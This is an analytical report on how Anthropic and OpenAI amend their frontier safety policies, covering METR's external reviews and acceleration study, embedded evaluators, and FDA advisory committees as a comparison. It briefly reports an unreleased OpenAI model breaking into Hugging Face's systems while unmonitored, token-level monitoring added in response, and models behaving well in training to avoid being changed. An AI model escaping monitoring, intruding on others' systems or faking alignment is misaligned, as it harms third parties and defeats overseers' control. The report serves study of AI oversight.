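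The timing supports both sides. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automated AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that it had. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Critics can argue that Anthropic changed the rules just as this requirement was about to apply, and Anthropic can reply that this was its last chance to change them without violating them.

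Anthropic writes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses while less careful ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". This weakens the argument for making the change without public consultation. Since Anthropic was preparing for a future problem, it could probably have spent a month or two hearing objections.

It is too early to judge whether public goals will work better than the old commitments, though there are some early successes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and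 September. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. The harder test will come when meeting a goal would delay an important model.

### What earlier consultation could have settled

If Anthropic had published a draft of version 3.0, security specialists could have said which protections a company can build alone and which need a government's help. Anthropic could also have asked rival developers and officials whether a pause at Anthropic would have changed their plans. Their answers would have been self-interested, but Anthropic's argument depends heavily on this question, and the company published little evidence on it.

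People who had relied on the old promise could also have explained how they relied on it, which might have led to a less disruptive transition. For example, Anthropic could have given six months' notice or kept the old commitment for models already in training. It could have done either without accepting that the rewrite was a mistake.

Experts disagree, for moral as well as factual reasons, about how far competitors' behaviour excuses a company for taking risks, so consultation could not have settled that question. It also could not have made the new promises binding, because the board could consult widely and then amend them again.

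### How comments after publication worked

Anthropic published version 3.1 after version 3.0 had been in effect for 37 days. During that time, according to the company, readers had noted two areas where the language could be clearer.

Anthropic clarified an ambiguous phrase about doubling the rate of progress in its threshold for automated AI research. The phrase refers to the progress of AI itself, not the productivity of researchers, and the current policy includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would give an 81-fold improvement, so a company has doubled the rate of progress if it achieves roughly that much in one year.

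Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less, because they also need computing power and time to run experiments. The two readings could therefore lead to different answers for the same company, and a careful outsider could notice this without confidential information.

The second issue was whether Anthropic could pause when the policy did not require it to. Some readers may have thought it could delay only under the listed conditions. Anthropic replied that it had always been free to pause in other circumstances and now stated this more clearly.

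Consulting this way lets anyone comment, not only people the company trusts, and they can respond to the actual policy instead of a summary. It also costs the company almost nothing. But Anthropic did not set a comment period, publish the comments it received or name the readers, so outsiders cannot tell what else the readers raised or why the company made no further changes.

The two points that Anthropic accepted were also easy to accept, because neither required it to restore a commitment or delay a model. The main objection to version 3.0 was that Anthropic had dropped its central promise, and the company did not restore it. By the time readers could object, Anthropic had announced the policy, defended it and begun to work under it, so reversing course would have been more embarrassing than changing a draft.

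Outside comments may also have influenced version 3.4. Anthropic wrote that it changed the automated-research threshold again because of "further issues that have come up in discussion". It did not say whether the discussion was with readers, external reviewers or its own staff.

### Clarifications and changes of substance

An amendment is substantive if the new wording could change how Anthropic must treat a model, or what it must do or disclose, and a clarification if it only makes explicit what everyone should already have understood. The table classifies the amendments made before and after the rewrite on this basis.

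| Version | Main change | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two | Substantive |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Substantive, looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that security had to withstand | Substantive, looser |
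| 3.1, April 2026 | Chose one meaning of "doubling the rate of progress" | Substantive for readers who understood it the other way |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Confirmed that Anthropic may pause when not required to | Clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | Substantive, stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Substantive |
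| 3.4, July 2026 | Excluded steady or slowing progress from the automated-research threshold | Substantive, narrower |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Reduced the number of staff who must receive unredacted Risk Reports | Substantive, looser |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a public Risk Report | Substantive, though Anthropic already did this |

Anthropic's labels do not always show how significant a change is. On its website it called version 2.2 a "minor revision", but the policy went from excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its security standard to excluding all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that a jailbreak was a likelier route to mass misuse. This may be right, but a security specialist would surely have wanted to comment, especially as Anthropic activated that standard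 for the first time in the same month.

Anthropic also described the same amendments differently on its website and in its changelog. On the website, it wrote that neither of the two updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged that parts of the new threshold were substantive. For version 2.1, the website summary mentions a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded, but omits the promise that this commitment replaced. The changelog includes both, so a reader who relied on the website would have missed that the change loosened the policy.

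Anthropic's short description of the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 conveys little about the change. The company wrote that the threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In March 2025 it depended on whether a model could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme. A model could greatly help such a programme without replacing its best scientist, so the choice of test matters. Even with the marked-up copy, a non-specialist would struggle to tell whether the company made the threshold easier or harder to reach.

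The most important amendment is the change to the automated-research threshold in version 3.4. To meet the part of the threshold that concerns faster progress, AI must now be advancing at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it observed before AI contributed much to the research.

Suppose new ideas became harder to find, which would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic defines the threshold this way because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. If other causes keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there may be no acceleration to worry about.

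This argument is reasonable, but so is the opposite view. A company whose progress already depends this heavily on AI may have handed over much of its research to systems it does not fully understand, even if the overall pace looks normal. The definition also affects more than external review. Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay apply only to models past this threshold, so narrowing the definition also narrowed the circumstances in which the company has promised to wait. Anthropic explained its reasoning in the changelog but did not mention this consequence there.

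### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply as a reaction to the breach.

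OpenAI made its most urgent changes without waiting for a new framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described monitoring that checks every token, the small units of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI had applied it since 7 August whenever Astra used tools, and made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its more capable models. The model that escaped had not been monitored this way. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do.

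OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite yet. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached the Critical level under the existing framework. Four weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It offered some initial guidelines and said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". That framework may be the promised rewrite or a separate document.

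OpenAI's safety news page listed no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors its models but does not replace the framework.

OpenAI has not said publicly whom it is consulting, and it is unclear from the outside which staff are responsible for the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its safeguards from inside the company. These organisations will learn things that could improve the framework, but their announced task is to assess models and safeguards,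 not to comment on a draft.

There is a good case for acting quickly after an incident like this. Once OpenAI knew that a model could escape while unmonitored, every week of consultation would have left other models running with the same weakness, and a public draft might have revealed that weakness to attackers. The people best able to answer outside comments were probably also repairing the systems.

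But this case applies to the monitoring, which OpenAI introduced at once, and much less to the framework. The new text has to settle questions that the 2025 framework left open and that will outlast the incident, such as what a company must do with a model at the Critical level and who may decide to continue training it. A company rewriting its rules soon after a hacking incident may also focus on hacking and overlook other dangers that biologists or other specialists could point out.

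OpenAI had at least three months after its announcement to publish a draft for comment. It could have left out the details useful to attackers and kept its emergency safeguards running while people commented. If it needed new rules sooner, it could have adopted a temporary version and asked for comments before making it permanent.

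## Outside reviewers with access to confidential evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep some of their safety evidence secret, which limits what a public comment period can achieve. In a confidential review, a company shows the evidence to a few outsiders, who then publish their conclusions without the secret details. Anthropic's RSP includes a procedure for this, and METR has carried out several such reviews.

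These reviewers judge a company's evidence and reasoning rather than its rules. But their findings can affect how the company applies those rules, as in the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

### When Anthropic must commission a review

Section 3.6 of the RSP covers external review of Risk Reports. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it, and promises to "work toward" comprehensive public reviews. A review is compulsory only when a Risk Report meets two conditions:

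- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold for automated AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside safety researcher who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets the first condition. The second is met if any one of the CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks the public version omits too much. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can raise concerns.

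Since April 2026, version 3.2 of the RSP has let the Trust request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even when neither condition is met. Anthropic must then arrange the review, and the Trust must approve the reviewer. These reviews may be private, so the public might never see the results.

Tying compulsory review to redactions makes sense, because readers who can check an argument themselves have less need of a reviewer with special access. But the redaction test could miss evidence that a company leaves out of a report without redacting anything. METR found that the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey, although Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions.

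### Who may review, and what they see

Reviewers need experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. They should also know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. Anthropic wants reviewers to have incentives to be candid, and it bars several conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.

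These minimum rules do not exclude friends, former colleagues, or organisations that depend on Anthropic for access instead of money. The ban on financial interests may also need clarifying now that Anthropic is going public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) gave 19 November as the date its shares were due to begin trading. The RSP does not specify whether a reviewer has a financial interest if their pension fund holds some of those shares.

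Reviewers receive an almost complete report. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights, so it cannot remove a passage merely because it is sensitive. It may divide the report among specialists as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. But the RSP does not guarantee access to the data behind the report, and Anthropic only expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions.

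The reviewers must assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They also explain any disagreement with its main claims and recommend ways to reduce the risks further. They judge whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions are sound, whether the redactions are fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement.

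Anthropic asks for a written review that it can make public. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

### Review after the decision

Ordinarily, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide on any related plans for development or release. They then share the report with the board and the Trust. Within a week, Anthropic sends it to the external reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days.

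Suppose the two executives approve a report on 1 June 2027, and Anthropic sends it to the board and publishes it the same day. The reviewers might receive it on 8 June and comment on 8 July. A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, which in this case is 2 May, so the public could wait 67 days from that date for an outside opinion on those models. Anthropic would not have to hold back a model in the meantime.

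When a report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Trust must approve it, and they could wait for the review before doing so. Anthropic also says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. Until it does, a review is more likely to influence the next decision than the one it examines.

METR's reviews have taken longer than 30 days, though the compulsory procedure did not apply because Anthropic had not concluded that any of the models had passed the threshold. On 6 March, METR officially began reviewing the February report's section on automated research, and it published its findings nine weeks later. Its review of the August report covered models as of 15 July and appeared on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, according to The Indian Express's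 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

### What METR's reviews found

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before the RSP included this procedure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that a model acting on its own could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

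A similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR also reviewed a version that it received on 3 March, so the text seems to have changed during the review, though not necessarily because of it.

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given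 the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic explained in the introduction that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model called for a higher safety level, and in one table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" soon. Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up with each of them. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this only through private correspondence, so the public could not have discovered it.

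The reviewers also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that its model could not fully automate research, but AI might greatly speed up research without doing all of it. For example, models could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Months of public use are reasonable evidence, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it first decides whether to release a model.

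It is unclear whether Anthropic corrected its account of the survey in the February report. METR wrote an "updated" review that assumed Anthropic would, and dropped two criticisms on that basis. In one version of its announcement, METR expected the public report to change to match. In another, it recommended that readers use the original review.

There is better evidence that Anthropic changed its practice. METR had recommended measures, such as the efficiency of algorithms, that might give earlier warning of faster progress, and Anthropic's August report used leading indicators. But Anthropic may have planned to use them anyway, since its older tests no longer worked.

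The terms of review also seem to have improved. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it didn't do so or redact anything. METR wanted Anthropic to have only the power to redact. When METR described the terms in November, it mentioned only Anthropic's right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

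The August review shows what a reviewer can learn from the private version of a report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. That is less than two, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller number. The Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

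### METR's study of AI-driven acceleration

METR's other publication of 5 November was its own study rather than a review of Anthropic's argument. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the increase was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers held about 15 interviews and saw data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers. In passages that thezvi quotes, METR disclosed that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic had declined to provide a small amount of relevant information.

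The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Method | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
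| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year. Its confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one method, and the choice of method matters at least as much. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

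METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by increasing the computing power used for training faster than before. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

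Employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. This figure came from interviews and informal polls, and METR had warned in May that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their own work. But even if the employees were right, their figure would be compatible with METR's estimate, because productivity and progress are different measures.

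The public has seen only part of METR's case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds but said the company was still weighing the decision.

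The safety reason for the redactions is serious, because if AI is doubling the pace of research, a detailed account of how could help rivals do the same and make the danger worse. But withholding that account also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains any particular redaction. McCandlish, who defends the redactions, is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That role includes helping to approve Risk Reports and making judgement calls about what the RSP means.

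For now, readers mostly have to trust METR. One reason to trust it is that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let Congress examine the evidence without disclosing it to competitors.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

The July wording of the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as expected without AI's help and twice as fast as the fastest earlier pace. Anthropic may have observed this doubling or only expect it. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

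METR's estimate doesn't show whether the pace had doubled, because its confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it. AI's share of the acceleration also matters. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would have multiplied it by only about 1.6. But this calculation treats METR's guess about AI's share as exact and assumes that AI did not help in the earlier period. Other reasonable assumptions could give a figure above two.

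Well-informed people therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the acceleration threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had done so by 15 July, although Zinner reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After reading the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. These views can all be reasonable, since progress may have sped up between July and October, and acceleration that Anthropic only expects also counts towards the threshold.

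Anthropic's own position changed quickly, as the passages Zinner quotes from its documents show.

| Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Acceleration is below a factor of two |
| Share-offering document, 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| First amendment, 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
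| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| Second amendment, 10 November | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single released model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the second, which are among the material Anthropic redacted from METR's study. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications would have missed it.

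The declaration's effect on compulsory review is also unclear. Under section 3.6, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold", but the declaration of 10 November is based on expectations about future models. Anthropic could argue that none of its current models is highly capable, so a heavily redacted report on them would not need a review. A critic could reply that this reading would defeat the purpose of allowing for expected progress in the threshold, which is to bring safeguards into force early.

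A compulsory review also requires a Risk Report. On 12 November, the August report was still the latest dated entry on the policy page, so no report that could trigger the duty had yet followed the declaration. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. McCandlish had also promised an analysis of the company's pace and where it stood against the RSP. If Anthropic publishes this analysis separately from a Risk Report, the duty in section 3.6 will not cover it, although the Trust can request a review of any Risk Report that follows.

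### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A reviewer who receives a finished report can examine only what the company chose to include. Embedded evaluators have continuing access to internal systems, documents or staff, so they may notice problems that nobody thought to report. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access".

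McCandlish said METR's November study was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and began well before it, but he thought the study showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea. His statement did not give the terms for those evaluators. The terms of METR's study are public and offer a useful comparison with those OpenAI announced in November for what it calls embedded assessors.

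| | METR's study at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The speed of Anthropic's research and AI's part in it | Different safety topics for each of four organisations |
| Internal access | Data on unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI | Some internal models and training processes |
| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews, and frequent meetings with two specialists | Some employees, with approval arrangements |
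| Publication | After Anthropic redacts non-public information | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

The details of OpenAI's programme come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what staff were worried about.

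Apollo Research, one of the four, explained that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives OpenAI some control over confidential information, but it could discourage the employees an assessor most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks their manager is ignoring a danger may not want the company to know they have spoken to an outsider.

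Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face breach, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he is not a neutral witness. But the published terms do fall short of what most people would take "employee-like access" to mean.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims. This answer would suit a set of specialist audits, but that is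 not what OpenAI promised. An assessor who sees only what is relevant to an agreed claim is less likely to discover that the company should have been examining something else.

Both companies can redact findings before publication. METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove, even when a reviewer has unusually good access. A reviewer with the right to disclose that redactions took place, and whether they affected the conclusions, can at least warn readers that the published case is incomplete.

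Funding affects independence too, because an organisation that received much of its income from OpenAI would have reason to soften its criticism. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from the companies for its work, though they give it free access and tokens, the credits that pay for using a model. NPR's account does not cover how OpenAI's assessors are funded.

Even an unpaid reviewer depends on the company's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists risk reviews and a test of monitoring systems at Anthropic, along with evaluations of both companies' models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a plan for METR to review two security incidents independently. This experience helps METR ask better questions, and it used information from an earlier review when it assessed the February report. But if Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR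 would lose access it needs for several kinds of work. Using more than one reviewer would reduce this dependence and make one organisation's blind spots easier to notice.

### How a finding could change the policy

A reviewer's finding can change the RSP only through the ordinary amendment process. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, but the RSP does not require them to consider an amendment when a reviewer finds a problem.

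Anthropic also does not ask reviewers whether its thresholds are in the right place. METR assessed the August report against a definition that Anthropic had adopted on 8 July, only a week before the date the report's assessment was based on. METR was free to criticise that definition, but under section 3.6 Anthropic asks reviewers about the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and about reducing risks.

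The board may also hear too little of what outsiders think. After approving a Risk Report, the two executives must send it to the board and the Trust with the internal feedback on it, but Anthropic doesn't require them to include external feedback. Directors can read a published review, but nobody has to put it on their agenda or record how they responded. Later Risk Reports must discuss changes to safeguards and missed goals, but need not address a reviewer's recommendations.

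It is hard to tell whether reviewers have already influenced the policy, because the changelog does not credit any outside reviewer. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements over the February report on 25 March, and on 2 April Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated research. METR sent its finished reviews on 27 April, and two days later Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over external review. METR may have contributed to either change.

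It is also unclear whether METR's study influenced the steps that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except on safety work. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both steps could slow the kind of acceleration METR had measured. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had caused it. METR's study may have added to the pressure, but nothing in his stated reasons shows that it did.

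Anthropic could show the connection by publishing a reply to each recommendation, with its reasons, before the next Risk Report. It could also send the board any criticism of a threshold and require a recorded decision on whether to amend that threshold. Anthropic should get advice on the new wording from people other than these reviewers, because a reviewer such as METR would find it harder to criticise a threshold it had helped to write.

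## Standing advisory boards and committees

Members of a standing advisory body serve for a set term and advise the same organisation on a series of questions. In a one-off consultation, a company can pick experts who are likely to approve of a particular draft and keep their answers private. This is harder with a standing body, because its members were appointed before the difficult question came up. They usually work from an agenda and record a collective view, often by voting, and sometimes the organisation has to reply. They can also compare what the organisation tells them with what it told them earlier.

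Continuity also has drawbacks. Members who value their position may avoid offending the people who can end it, and the organisation can still ignore their advice. AI companies have little experience with standing boards, though Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators have used standing committees for decades, and researchers have studied those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) most closely.

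### How an FDA committee meets

The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. According to the FDA, each of its advisory committees ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, and members serve for up to four years. Most members are scientists or doctors, and most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative. Anyone can nominate themselves or someone else. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* that the agency also adds temporary voting members to particular meetings for their expertise.

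The director of the FDA division reviewing a product usually decides whether to call an advisory committee meeting. The FDA announces the meeting at least 15 days ahead, with the topics and instructions for public comments, and sends committee members briefing papers. The public gets less time to read these papers. In *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, Public Citizen complained that the agency typically released them only two business days before a meeting, and asked for five to seven.

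At the meeting, FDA staff and the company that makes the product both present their case, and members of the public can speak at an open hearing. The committee then discusses the evidence and usually votes. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends several precautions:

- Members discuss the matter fully before voting, so that nobody hears an important objection too late.
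- The question is not leading and avoids double negatives.
- Everyone votes at the same moment, because people who vote in turn may follow those before them.
- Someone reads out each member's name and vote for the public record, and members may explain their votes.

The wording of a question can affect the answer, as METR warned about Anthropic's staff survey. The FDA committee's chair can put an extra question to a vote after checking with officials that it is appropriate, so the agency does not entirely control what the experts are asked.

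After the meeting, the FDA makes its own decision.

### How often the FDA follows the votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time, and was stricter in three-quarters of those cases.

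Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with the FDA's actions. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 88 per cent of these votes, most of which concerned whether to approve a new drug.

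| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, in large part because the researchers waited different lengths of time before counting approvals. After one year, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that a committee supported and had approved eight that a committee opposed, so it looked stricter. By November 2022, only five drugs that a committee supported were still unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 that a committee opposed. Many of the late approvals may have rested on new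 evidence, but the agency rarely asked the committee to look at it.

The evidence is less consistent for votes on safety measures, such as adding warnings or withdrawing a drug. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Zhang's team found 13 disagreements in 27 such votes, 12 of them because the FDA had not taken the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues found only three in 26. The studies covered different products and years. Daval's team also allowed the FDA more time to act, so an adviser who wanted prompt action might reasonably prefer Zhang's figure.

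High agreement also doesn't prove that the committees influenced the FDA. If the agency had ignored the votes and approved every new drug in the last column of the table, it would still have agreed with 71 per cent of the votes, because the committees supported most of the drugs. The difference between the rows is more informative, since the agency approved almost every drug the committees supported but only a third of those they opposed. But the agency and the committees were looking at the same trials, so both would tend to reject a drug that did not work.

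Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may instead be good at predicting what the FDA already intended to do, or that the agency may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. To tell whether the advisers influenced a decision or merely agreed with it, researchers would need to know what officials planned before each meeting, which they could not observe in these studies.

There is some evidence that a vote at least makes it harder to defend a decision that goes against it. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its committee had voted almost unanimously against it, and the decision drew heavy public criticism. If the same experts had objected in a private phone call, fewer people would have known that the agency had overruled them. Zhang's team also found that the FDA departed from its advisers more often when they were divided. Officials may give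 less weight to a narrow vote, but the evidence was also likely harder to judge in those cases.

### When the agency stops asking

The FDA usually does not have to call an advisory committee meeting. Drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees had reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but only 6 per cent in 2021. The agency continued to follow most of the advice it requested.

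The decline became sharper in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, and that the FDA went against the vote after three of them. Seven meetings are too few to show a trend in how often the FDA agrees with its committees. In September George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering abandoning meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA".

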